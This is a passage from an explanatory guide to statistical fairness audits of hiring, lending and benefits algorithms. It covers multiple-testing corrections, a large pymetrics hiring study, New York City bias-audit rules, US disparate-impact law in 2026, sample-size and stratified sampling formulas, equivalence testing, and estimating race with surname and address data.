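| Rank | p-value | Limit | Flagged without correction? | Flagged after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.01 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.02 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.03 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 0.041 | 0.04 | Yes | No |
| 5 | 0.300 | 0.05 | No | No |

On average, at most 5% of the jobs flagged this way are false alarms, provided the tests are independent or related in certain ways. The stricter Bonferroni correction would apply the limit of 0.01 to every job and flag only one of the five. It suits someone who must avoid even one false accusation. An employer deciding which jobs to examine more closely can tolerate a few false leads, so Benjamini-Hochberg is normally the better choice.

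When there are more than two groups, the true false-alarm rate can exceed the nominal 5%, because the rule compares each group with the one that has the highest rate, and that group may be highest partly by luck.

### Four million applications through one vendor

Bommasani and colleagues applied these tests to 4,197,168 applications, which 3,372,132 people submitted to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. One vendor, pymetrics, screened every application. Applicants played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each employer, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. A score above 0.5 counted as a recommendation. Employers were unlikely to consider anyone who scored lower, although some divided the scores into finer bands.

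Earlier research by pymetrics pooled all the applications and found no disparity large enough to prompt scrutiny under US rules. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result from pooled data, but a different one when they tested each position separately.

| | Pooled selection rate | Pooled impact ratio | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | After Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
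| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% |

The percentages in the last two columns are shares of the positions tested, not of all 1,746. To be tested, a position needed at least 30 applicants who had stated their race. For Black applicants, 136 of the 772 positions tested showed adverse impact before the correction and 82 after it. If the correction worked as designed, about four of those 82 would be false alarms.

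Some of these positions attracted many applicants. They received 25.87% of all applications from Black applicants (39,986), and 30.70% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' own summary for general readers, mistakenly gives 26% as the share of Black applicants rather than the share of their applications.

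Pooling positions by type of work would still have hidden adverse impact in individual positions. In computing and mathematical jobs, the aggregate impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the 0.8 threshold, but 15 of the 48 positions tested showed adverse impact before correction and eight did after it. Architecture and engineering was the only occupational group with aggregate ratios below 0.8 (0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants).

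The study also includes a total that can't cancel, the shortfall. For each position with adverse impact, Bommasani and colleagues calculated how many more people the model would have recommended if it had chosen the disadvantaged group as often as the most selected one:

shortfall = Σⱼ n(g, j) × [s(top, j) − s(g, j)]

where n(g, j) is the group's number of applications to position j. The total was 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants. Dividing the Black shortfall by the 39,986 applications gives an average gap of 29 percentage points, so these were not positions that had narrowly failed the test. A shortfall can never be negative, however, and summing it over every position would add up chance differences as well as real ones. Limiting it to positions that fail a significance test avoids most of that.

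These disparities appeared even though pymetrics tried to remove them from each model before releasing it. In a study that pymetrics funded, outside researchers had inspected seven of its models and confirmed that training constrained them to avoid adverse impact. A model can meet such a constraint on the vendor's data and fail it on actual applicants, for the reasons given in the previous section. Bommasani and colleagues did not establish whether that happened here.

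About 60% of applicants did not state their race, so the researchers could not determine it. They expect that this led them to undercount adverse impact, because some positions had too few people of known race to test. But people who state their race may differ from those who do not, which could shift the measured gaps in either direction. A later section covers missing group data. The applications date from December 2018 to December 2022, and other vendors' tools, particularly those that read CVs, may behave differently. Many applicants were outside the United States, so for them the four-fifths rule served only as a benchmark.

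The study shows that a pooled ratio can look reassuring even when there are large disparities in many of the jobs it combines. It cannot show that the models were unlawful or that a less discriminatory alternative existed, because it had no measure of how well applicants would have done the work and no record of whom the employers hired.

### Whose data a New York City audit may use

New York City's Local Law 144 covers automated tools that substantially assist or replace an employer's judgement in hiring or promotion. According to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, an employer must obtain an independent bias audit every year, publish it, and tell candidates about the tool. The audit reports impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. It does not have to cover age or disability, and the law sets no minimum ratio.

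The city's rules allow an audit to pool data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer can rely on such an audit if it contributed data from its own use of the tool or has never used the tool. When there is too little real data for a statistically meaningful audit, the auditor may use test data instead, and the published summary must explain why the auditor used test data and how the auditor obtained them.

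The rules do not specify how much data an employer must contribute. A company that selects 60% of men and 40% of women has an impact ratio of 0.67. If it supplies 500 applicants of each sex to an audit that covers 25,000 of each, and the other employers together select half of each sex, the audit will report a ratio of 0.99. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's worked example appears to merge all the data this way, without separating positions or even employers. They recommend that auditors measure each position separately.

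For tools that give scores instead of a yes or no, the audit calculates the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. An employer that interviews only the top tenth would learn little from this, because two groups can score above the median at the same rate and still be very unequally represented in the top tenth. Pooling data from several employers adds to the problem, because the median then depends on other employers' applicants.

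Few employers have published audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. Because employers decide whether the law covers their tools, an outsider cannot tell whether a missing audit breaks the law.

The city's own checks have not filled the gap. The New York State Comptroller examined enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 and found it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer and worker protection department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, but state auditors found 17 possible cases among the same companies, as RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports. The Comptroller's summary, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025)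 reposted, notes that the department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. The department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting.

### Disparate impact in US law at the end of 2026

Federal agencies are abandoning disparate impact, but Congress has not repealed it. President Trump's Executive Order 14281, signed on April 23, 2025, aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". According to the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Trump’s Executive Order*, it directed the EEOC, the Justice Department and other agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. In December 2025 the Justice Department followed with a rule on recipients of federal money, issued without public comment. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program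 expects other agencies to make similar changes. These rules matter for AI systems outside hiring because many benefit offices, hospitals and housing bodies receive federal funds.

Federal agencies are withdrawing the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, the 1978 document that contains the four-fifths rule. After the Justice Department issued an opinion against disparate-impact liability in June 2026, the Office of Personnel Management removed references to the guidelines from the federal hiring rules. The Department of Labor's *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations* ended the version for federal contractors on October 26, 2026. The EEOC projected in its agenda that it would issue a final rule withdrawing its version in November 2026, effective January 2027, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, which warns that such dates often slip. Law360 reports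 that the proposal has gone to the White House for review.

Under the guidelines' section on records, employers should also keep information on adverse impact "for each job" (Code of Federal Regulations, *Documentation of impact and validity evidence*, 2000). The EEOC planned to repeal those record-keeping duties through a separate proposal. On December 8, 2026, it voted 2–1 to stop collecting annual figures on the race, ethnicity and sex of large companies' workers (NPR, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*, 2026). Investigators used those figures to decide which employers to look at, but the figures couldn't be used to calculate a selection rate because they counted employees, not applicants.

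Title VII itself is unchanged, and private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring claims. As Ogletree Deakins explains, a plaintiff must show that a particular selection procedure causes a disparate impact, and the employer must then prove that the procedure is related to the position in question and consistent with business necessity. The statute's test therefore also focuses on one procedure and one position, so a vendor's pooled ratio would be a poor answer to such a claim.

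Several states are moving the other way. Since January 1, 2026, Illinois has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice when they use it, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). California's civil rights regulations have expressly covered automated hiring systems since October 2025. Employers there must keep the related data for four years, and a court or agency may consider whether an employer tested for bias and how recently, well and broadly it did so. Colorado passed a law on discrimination by high-risk AI systems in 2024, then postponed it to June 30, 2026. An employer there should check which version of the law now applies before designing an audit around it.

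## How many cases to sample, and how to draw them

A test can miss a disparity because it includes too few cases. Its power is the probability that it detects a disparity of a given size when that disparity exists. Testers commonly aim for 80% power, which leaves a one-in-five chance of missing the disparity.

### The sample-size formula

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give this formula for comparing two groups:

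n = [Z(1−α/2) + Z(1−β)]² × [σ₁²/p₁ + σ₂²/(1 − p₁)] / (gap − tolerance)²

- n is the total number of cases from both groups.
- α is the chance of a false alarm that the tester accepts. At the usual 5%, Z(1−α/2) is 1.96.
- 1 − β is the power. At 80%, Z(1−β) is 0.84.
- p₁ is the share of the sample that comes from group 1.
- σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances in the two groups, which measure how much individual cases differ. For a selection rate s, the variance is s(1 − s).
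- The gap is the disparity that the tester wants to be able to detect, and the tolerance is the largest disparity that the tester would accept, often zero.

A measured gap varies from sample to sample, and its standard error is the typical size of this variation. The measured gap is significant if it exceeds the tolerance by at least 1.96 standard errors. For 80% of samples to reach that threshold, the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors above it, or 2.8 above the tolerance. The formula gives the sample size that makes the standard error small enough to meet this condition.

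Suppose that an employer selects 50% of one group and 45% of another, and that half the sample comes from each. With zero tolerance, the tester needs

n = 7.85 × (0.25/0.5 + 0.2475/0.5) / 0.05² ≈ 3,100

applicants and no outcome labels. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, a gap half as wide needs about four times as many applicants, or 12,500. Tolerating a gap of 2 points raises the original figure to about 8,700.

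A true positive rate needs far more cases, because only people who have the outcome count towards it. If 10% of benefit claims contain overpayments, a tester must find out the truth about ten claims, on average, to get one that is useful. The variance per sampled case is therefore

σ² = TPR × (1 − TPR) / base rate

With true positive rates of 80% and 75%, the variances are 1.6 and 1.875, and the tester needs

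n = 7.85 × (1.6/0.5 + 1.875/0.5) / 0.05² ≈ 21,800

labelled cases, of which only about 2,200 have the outcome. A false positive rate has the opposite property. With the same base rate, a gap between 20% and 25% needs only about 2,400 labelled cases, since nine in ten of them count.

Singh and colleagues illustrate the formula with a model that predicts from US census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. Detecting a 9-point gap in selection rates between Black and white people takes 855 cases, but detecting an 11-point gap in true positive rates takes 1,379. Detecting a 0.3-point gap in how often the model's predictions of low income are right takes 846,671. For any given measure, the required sample grows without limit as the gap to be detected shrinks.

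### Sampling each group separately

The figure of 21,800 assumes equal numbers from each group. In a simple random sample, every case has the same chance of selection, so a group that makes up 4% of the population makes up about 4% of the sample. If this is the group with the lower true positive rate, the tester needs

n = 7.85 × (1.6/0.96 + 1.875/0.04) / 0.05² ≈ 152,000

labelled cases. About 146,000 of them come from the larger group, where most add very little.

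A stratified sample avoids this waste because the tester chooses how many people to draw from each group. The tester needs to know people's groups before sampling, which a later section covers, and each group needs to have enough people. If the agency has only 4,000 claimants from the smaller group, the tester cannot reach the 10,900 needed. Even with labels for all 4,000 and for 50,000 others, the smallest gap the tester could detect with 80% power is about 6 points. That calculation treats this year's claimants as a sample of the people the system will judge later.

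Equal numbers are not always the best split. Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, gives more cases to the group where individual cases vary more:

p₁ = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂)

In the example above, the split that minimizes the total sample is 48% and 52%, which is nearly equal. The choice of split matters more when base rates differ. If they are 20% and 5%, with the same true positive rates of 80% and 75%, drawing 68% of the sample from the second group reduces the total from about 28,600 cases, with an equal split, to about 25,200.

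Another version of Neyman allocation, which de Vos, Dhasade and colleagues (2024) describe in *Fairness Auditing with Multi-Agent Collaboration*, is for estimating a population average. It accounts for each group's size as well as its variation, so it would give the 4% group only about 4% of the sample. That suits estimating the system's overall error rate, but it is a poor choice for measuring a disparity.

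Both versions require the tester to know the variation within each group in advance. De Vos and colleagues consider this unrealistic and use Neyman allocation mainly as a benchmark. Singh and colleagues suggest estimating the variation from training data, earlier audits or a small pilot study. A rough estimate is usually good enough, because a split close to the best one requires only slightly more cases in total.

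Oversampling a small group distorts any figure that combines groups. Suppose a system makes errors in 10% of cases from the larger group and 20% from a group that makes up 4% of the population, and the tester samples 1,000 cases from each. The error rate in the sample is 15%, but the population's is 0.96 × 10% + 0.04 × 20% = 10.4%. To recover the population rate, the tester multiplies each group's rate by its share of the population and adds the results. Equivalently, the tester can weight each case by its group's share of the population divided by the group's share of the sample, which gives 1.92 for the larger group and 0.08 for the smaller. The tester can compare the two groups without weights, but needs them to compare women with men in this sample, because women and men each include members of both groups.

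Weights also matter within a group if the tester samples by decision. Suppose that an agency flagged 1,000 of a group's 10,000 claims, and a tester checks 500 flagged and 500 unflagged claims. Of these, 300 flagged and 20 unflagged claims contain overpayments. Dividing 300 by 320 gives a true positive rate of 94%, which is badly wrong. Each flagged claim in the sample represents two claims, and each unflagged one represents 18, so the estimate is

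(300 × 2) / (300 × 2 + 20 × 18) = 62.5%

The margin of error is about 10 points either way because the result depends so heavily on those 20 claims. Checking 1,000 claims at random would have been at least as precise, even though it would have found only about 96 overpayments instead of 320.

### Cases that are not a random sample

The formula assumes random sampling within each group. Testers often use a convenience sample instead, such as people who volunteered, people who complained, or cases that staff had already reviewed for another reason. Singh and colleagues advise limiting conclusions to the population the tester sampled. The gap among people who complained might be much larger or smaller than the gap among all applicants, and testers can't tell from the sample alone.

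Non-response can turn a random sample into a convenience sample. For example, an outside auditor might survey job applicants because the employer will not share its records. Suppose the employer rejects 50% of applicants in both groups. In group A, 40% of both successful and rejected applicants reply. In group B, 40% of successful applicants reply but only 20% of rejected ones do. The survey would then show a rejection rate of 50% for group A and 33% for group B, a false gap of 17 points. Sending out ten times as many surveys would make the auditor more confident in this result without correcting it.

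Since 70% of group B did not reply, its true rejection rate could be anywhere from 10% to 80% on the survey evidence alone. The auditor could narrow this range by choosing 100 non-respondents at random, following up with them by phone, and using their answers to represent the other non-respondents. This is usually a better use of money than sending more letters.

Cases can also come in clusters, such as decisions by the same caseworker or applications by the same person. Two decisions by one strict caseworker tell the tester less than two decisions by different people. Survey statisticians adjust for this with

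effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

where m is the number of cases in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between cases in the same cluster. If 62 caseworkers each make 50 of the 3,100 decisions in the first example, and ρ is only 0.05, the sample is worth about 900 independent decisions.

This penalty is right if each caseworker handles only one group. If every caseworker handles both, a strict caseworker raises the refusal rate for both groups, so much of the effect cancels out of the gap between them. The margin of error then widens with variation in how unequally caseworkers treat the groups. In either case, 50 decisions from each of 200 caseworkers give a more precise estimate than 500 decisions from each of 20. Hiring data have the same problem when people apply more than once, as some did in Bommasani and colleagues' study.

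### Small groups and intersections

A system can treat women and older people acceptably on average and still treat older women badly. But testing combinations of attributes quickly leaves too few people in each group. In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) combine three two-valued attributes with three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and 12 nationalities, which gives 2,592 groups even without age. The 21,800 labelled cases from the earlier example would average about eight people per group, and fewer than one who had the outcome. Real groups are very uneven in size, so many would be empty.

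*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates how extreme a small group's results must be before a tester can conclude that the system disadvantages it. If the system refuses 30% of people overall, a group of ten needs at least six refusals. If it refuses half of everyone, the group needs at least nine. If it refuses 90%, no group smaller than 35 can provide significant evidence of a disadvantage, even if every member is refused, because 35 people treated like everyone else would all be refused about 2.5% of the time (0.9³⁵), and a smaller group would all be refused more often.

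Their procedure uses two tests. If a group and the rest of the population each have at least 30 favourable and 30 unfavourable decisions, the tester calculates a conventional confidence interval for the gap in selection rates. Otherwise, the tester uses a Bayesian method, which:

1. starts from a flat prior, so that no combination of rates is favoured in advance;
2. updates it with the observed decisions;
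3. draws many plausible pairs of selection rates from the result and calculates the gap for each;
4. reports a disparity if the middle 95% of those gaps excludes zero.

Ferrara and colleagues used the COMPAS data to compare their procedure with a fixed rule that flagged any gap above 10 points. For one small group, the fixed rule flagged a gap in about half of 20 random splits of the data, while their procedure gave the same result in all 20. In a large group from a census dataset, the fixed rule missed a smaller but statistically significant gap.

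*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) uses these intervals to give each model a single score, so that testers can rank models. It counts only the part of each group's gap that chance cannot plausibly explain, so a gap of 12 points with an interval from 3 to 21 scores 3. A group whose interval includes zero scores zero. The model's score is the average over all the groups, so a low score may mean that the model treats the groups alike or that most of them are tiny. Another approach, which Himmelreich and colleagues criticise, multiplies each gap by the group's share of the population. If the limit for this weighted gap is 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1% of the population would pass even if the model were wrong about every member and right about everyone else.

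A tester can get more from small groups by borrowing strength, which means using what other groups reveal about them. If the data include few older women but many older people and many women, those larger groups give some indication of how the system treats older women. *SureMap* (2024) models each combination of sex and age as the sum of an effect shared by everyone, an effect of sex, an effect of age, and a remainder specific to the combination. In simplified form, the estimate for one cell, meaning one such combination, is

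estimate = w × cell's own rate + (1 − w) × rate predicted from sex and age

w = τ² / (τ² + v/n)

where n is the number of people in the cell, v is the variance of a single case, and τ is how far cells typically stray from their predicted rates. Suppose that the system makes errors for 30% of the older women in the sample, that the prediction is 15%, and that τ is 5 points. With 20 older women, w is 0.28 and the estimate is 19%. With 500, w is 0.91 and the estimate is 29%.

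*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) reports reliable estimates from a related method for groups with fewer than 25 observations. Such methods are more accurate on average across groups, but they can hide a harm that affects only one combination of traits. If the true error rate for older women is 30%, the modelled estimate from 20 people will typically be around 19%. The tester should therefore report the raw rate and its interval alongside the modelled estimate.

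Even with modelling, a tester still needs to collect more cases where a harm is most plausible, for example by naming five or ten combinations of attributes in advance and oversampling those. This also limits the number of tests, and so the correction for multiple testing described in the previous section. Stratifying on every attribute at once can make estimates less accurate. De Vos and colleagues studied auditors who each examine a different attribute of the same system. Sharing results generally made the auditors' estimates more accurate, but planning the sample jointly across every combination of attributes sometimes made them less accurate as the number of attributes grew.

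### Using earlier answers to choose the next case

All the methods described so far fix the sampling plan before the main test. Adaptive sampling instead chooses each new case based on the answers already received. It appeals most to outside auditors, who may have to pay for each query or may only be allowed a limited number.

*Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) introduces one such method, BAFA. It estimates the difference between two groups in AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case with the outcome than to one without it. BAFA starts with a small stratified sample, then trains two small language models to reproduce the scores received so far. One model has the largest gap between groups that is consistent with those scores, and the other has the smallest, so the true gap should lie between the two. BAFA then queries the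 cases where the two models' scores differ most, because those answers should narrow the range fastest. It repeats the training and querying until the range is narrow enough.

Hartmann and colleagues tested it on a hate speech detector they had deliberately biased, and on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, which they asked to infer people's occupations from short biographies. They counted the queries needed to bring the average error in the gap below a chosen limit.

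| System | Error limit | BAFA | Stratified sampling | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech detector | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 | 41 times |
| Hate speech detector | 0.05 | 80 | 452 | 5.7 times |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 | 5 times |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.05 | 148 | 212 | 1.4 times |

The 41-fold saving comes from the artificial case with a large built-in disparity. The results for GPT-4.1-mini are probably a better guide to ordinary audits. On that model, BAFA did worse than simple sampling for the first 100 to 120 queries. Its range was also less reliable for that model, which differs greatly from the small models BAFA uses to imitate it.

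BAFA reduces the number of queries an auditor must make, but it assumes that the auditor already knows the group and true outcome for every case in a pool of about 50,000. An organisation testing its own system usually has the opposite problem, with every score on file but few true outcomes. Adaptive sampling also makes the chosen cases unrepresentative by design, so the tester cannot simply average their results. Checking the results repeatedly and stopping once they look good creates a further problem, which the section on repeated measurement covers.

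### Showing that a gap is small

A test can miss a real disparity when the sample is too small, yet testers often report "no significant disparity" as if it meant there was none. If an employer selects 50% of one group and 45% of another, a test with 100 people from each will detect the difference only about 11% of the time. Even if the test finds identical selection rates, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −14 to 14 percentage points. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) points out that a clean audit result looks the same whether there is no disparity, the audit examined the wrong features, or the group was too small.

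The conventional test assumes that the groups are treated equally until the data show otherwise. To demonstrate that a gap is small, the tester reverses this assumption. The null hypothesis becomes that the gap is at least as large as a tolerance δ, and the data must refute it:

H₀: |gap| ≥ δ, against H₁: |gap| < δ

The standard method, two one-sided tests (TOST), tests whether the gap is significantly below δ and whether it is significantly above −δ. At a significance level of 5%, both tests succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between −δ and δ. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) allows three verdicts. The system passes if the interval lies inside the tolerance band and fails if it lies entirely outside. If the interval crosses a limit, the verdict is "insufficient information".

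Here are four invented results for selection rates near 50%, with a tolerance of 5 points:

| People in each group | Measured gap | 90% interval | Conventional test | Reversed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 points | −9.6 to 13.6 | Not significant | Insufficient information |
| 2,000 | 2 points | −0.6 to 4.6 | Not significant | Pass |
| 20,000 | 2 points | 1.2 to 2.8 | Significant | Pass |
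| 2,000 | 9 points | 6.4 to 11.6 | Significant | Fail |

The conventional test gives the same result in the first two rows, although only the second is good evidence that the gap is small. In the third row, it flags a gap that the tester had already decided to accept.

Showing that a gap is within tolerance can take a large sample. If the true gap is zero, a tester needs about 3,400 people in two equal groups for an 80% chance of showing that it is below 5 points in either direction. The number rises to 6,900 if the true gap is 2 points and to about 62,000 if it is 4 points. Huang and Hooker's sample-size formula accounts for only one limit of the tolerance band. When the true gap is zero, the result could cross either limit, so a test with the sample size their formula gives would pass only 60% of the time instead of the intended 80%.

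The same approach works for an impact ratio. With a minimum of 0.8, the interval for the ratio's logarithm must lie between −0.223 and 0.223, so that neither group's rate is less than four-fifths of the other's. Huang and Hooker examined quotes from 34 Illinois car insurers for an identical driver. They required premiums to meet both a ratio limit and a dollar limit, and all 34 insurers failed. Premiums in mostly non-white zip codes were $34 to $158 a year higher than in white zip codes of comparable risk, though the industry disputes the measure of risk.

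The burden of proof should depend on the purpose of the test. Singh and colleagues consider the conventional null hypothesis, that the system is fair, suitable for an outside auditor, because rejecting it supports a finding of unfairness. They suggest that an internal team might reverse it. Himmelreich and colleagues call presuming fairness the optimist's starting point and presuming unfairness the pessimist's. They warn that the optimist's can reward an organisation for collecting little data, since a small enough sample will rarely reveal a problem. Under the pessimist's, an organisation that wants to pass has a reason to collect more. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) distinguishes between certifying a violation, where the priority is to avoid false accusations, and screening, where the aim is to notice gaps that are starting to exceed the tolerance.

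Anterior, a company whose software recommends whether health insurers should approve treatment, used a tolerance band to test its deployed system. In *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*, Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026) compared the system's recommendations with nurses' decisions in 7,166 cases. They set the tolerance at 5 points and used the stricter 95% interval. Error rates differed by half a point between the sexes, with an interval from −1.7 to 0.7. The system passed this comparison because the whole interval was within the tolerance.

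The files recorded race in only 920 cases. The error rates were 6.7% for non-white patients and 7.3% for white patients, with an interval for the difference from −4.8 to 3.7 points. This interval lies just inside the band, but the test had only 51% power to detect a 5-point gap. After adjustment for the type of treatment and one other characteristic, the interval extended slightly beyond the band. Selvaraj and colleagues therefore called the result for race inconclusive. The adjusted interval is a better reason for that conclusion than the low power, because an interval's width already reflects the sample size.

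Their 5-point tolerance is open to question because, with error rates of around 6%, the system could err nearly twice as often for one group as for another and still pass. Huang and Hooker advise setting the tolerance before examining the data, which prevents a tester from widening it to get a pass. But a tolerance set in advance can still be unreasonable, so the tester also needs to explain why a gap of that size would be acceptable to the people in the group with the higher error rate.

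## When group membership is not recorded

Most of the measures described so far require knowing each person's group. Anterior knew the race of only 13% of the patients in its test, and many organisations know less. When group information is missing, a tester can ask people which group they belong to, estimate it from other data, or work out which disparities are consistent with what is known.

### Why the data are missing

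The law sometimes restricts the collection of data on group membership. US lenders must show that they do not discriminate by race, but they generally may not require applicants for credit cards or car loans to state their race (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018, *Fairness Under Unawareness*). They may invite applicants to volunteer this information if they use it only to check compliance. Federal law does authorise mortgage lenders to record applicants' race. US health plans also lack race data on most of their members, partly because collecting the data is expensive and partly because members fear discrimination (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019, *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*).

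Other organisations could collect the data but choose not to. Some have privacy policies that favour holding as little personal data as possible, and others fear bad publicity, according to Fabris, Esuli and colleagues (2021) in *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes*.

When organisations do ask, many people decline, as most of the pymetrics applicants did. LinkedIn runs a voluntary survey, but only about 6% of its US members have reported their race or ethnicity, according to *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026).

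People who answer can differ considerably from those who don't. Among LinkedIn members who reported their race, 34.6% of white members and 33.4% of Black members held senior jobs. LinkedIn's estimates for a random sample of all its US members were 23.3% and 21.9%. The gap between the groups was similar, but a test of a job recommendation system that used only the survey respondents would give far too much weight to people in senior jobs. LinkedIn tried to correct for this by modelling how likely each member was to respond. The correction moved the estimates in the right direction but not by the right amount, and LinkedIn would have had to recalibrate it for every system it tested.

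### Estimating race from surname and address

Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) estimates the probability that a person belongs to each racial or ethnic group. It uses two tables from the US census, one showing the racial make-up of people with each common surname and the other showing where members of each group live. Bayes' rule combines them:

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)

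Here r is a group, s is the surname, g is the place, and the sum runs over all the groups. The table shows the calculation for an invented surname and ZIP code, with three groups for simplicity.

| Group | Share of people with this surname | Share of the group living in this ZIP code | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60% | 0.002% | 0.0012% | 16% |
| Black | 30% | 0.020% | 0.0060% | 78% |
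| Hispanic | 10% | 0.005% | 0.0005% | 6% |

Each group's probability is its product divided by the sum of the products, which is 0.0077%. Based on the surname alone, the person is probably white and has a 30% probability of being Black. Adding the ZIP code raises that 30% to 78%, because a Black American is ten times as likely as a white American to live there.

The formula assumes that surname and place are independent within each group. Osoba and colleagues consider this assumption likely to be wrong in practice. Asian Americans with Vietnamese surnames, for example, do not live in the same places as those with Korean surnames. The result also describes residents, while a tester needs to know about applicants. If the Black residents of this ZIP code rarely apply to a particular lender, 78% is too high an estimate for that lender's applicants. And BISG covers only race and ethnicity, so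 it cannot be used to measure disparities by disability or religion.

### Likeliest group or weighted average

A tester can use these probabilities to assign each person to the likeliest group, often leaving out anyone whose highest probability is below a cut-off such as 80%. The alternative is to count everyone partly in each group. A person with the probabilities above would count as 0.78 of a Black applicant, 0.16 of a white one and 0.06 of a Hispanic one. The weighted selection rate for group r is

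rate(r) = Σᵢ P(i is in r) × Yᵢ / Σᵢ P(i is in r)

where Yᵢ is 1 if person i received the favourable decision and 0 otherwise.

Both methods can be badly wrong. Suppose 100 people from each of two areas apply for loans. In the richer area, 70 applicants belong to group A and 30 to group B, and in the poorer area the numbers are reversed. The tester knows these shares but not each applicant's group. The first two rows of the table use examples from Chen and colleagues, and the other two are further invented cases. Gaps are in percentage points.

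| Approved in richer area (A, B) | Approved in poorer area (A, B) | True gap | Gap using likeliest group | Gap using weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| 70%, 80% | 20%, 30% | 10 | 46 | 18 |
| 80%, 70% | 30%, 20% | 30 | 54 | 22 |
| 80%, 50% | 80%, 50% | 30 | 12 | 5 |

The likeliest-group method counts everyone in the richer area as a member of group A and everyone in the poorer area as a member of group B, so it measures the gap between areas. This overstates the gap between groups in the first three rows, where the lender approves far more people from the richer area.

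The weighted method is exact in the first row, because the lender treats neighbours alike regardless of group. In the third row, the lender approves 77% of applicants from the richer area and 23% from the poorer one. The weighted estimate for group A is 0.7 × 77% + 0.3 × 23%, or 60.8%, but the group's true rate is 65%. For group B, the estimate is 39.2% and the true rate is 35%. The method applies each area's average rate to both groups, so it misses the part of the gap that exists within each area.

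Chen and colleagues derive the size of this error:

estimated rate − true rate = −E[Cov(G, Y | Z)] / P(G = 1)

G is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else, and Z is the information used to estimate group membership, such as surname and address. The covariance is positive if group members do better than other people with the same surname and address. If the advantaged group does better in this comparison, its estimated rate is too low and the other group's is too high, so the weighted gap is too small. If the disadvantaged group does better instead, as in the second row, the weighted gap is too large.

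The last row is the most worrying for a tester. The lender ignores where people live and approves 80% of group A and 50% of group B everywhere, yet the weighted method measures a gap of only 5 points instead of 30. Both methods are least sensitive to disparities unrelated to the information used to guess people's groups.

An AI system gives the same answer to two people with identical files. If the tester estimates each person's probability of group membership accurately, using every input the system uses, then people with the same inputs get the same decision whatever their group, and the probability-weighted estimate of the system's selection rates is unbiased. Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) uses only surname and address, so it rarely meets this condition. Staff who meet applicants in person can also treat people with identical files differently.

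To see which error dominates in practice, Chen and colleagues used about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 that included applicants' race. The public records omit surnames, so they estimated race from the census tract, a small statistical area. Assigning each applicant to the most likely group exaggerated the gaps in approval between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones. Weighting applicants by their probability of belonging to each group made the same gaps too small, because most people lived in tracts where white applicants were approved more often than their Black or Hispanic neighbours. Raising the minimum probability for assigning a group from 50% to 90% made the exaggeration worse. It also increased the share of applicants left out from 6.5% to 63%, and those who remained all came from highly segregated tracts.

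This matters in court and in settlement talks. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used BISG in its case against Ally Bank, which led to a $98 million settlement over car loans to minority borrowers. Critics objected that the method exaggerates disparities. The weighted method is usually the better choice because its error has only one source. If a tester has good reason to think white applicants do better than otherwise similar minority applicants with the same surname and address, the weighted gap is a cautious estimate of the true gap. The study of US tax audits described in the next section also used estimates of race.

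### When no dataset contains both group and decision

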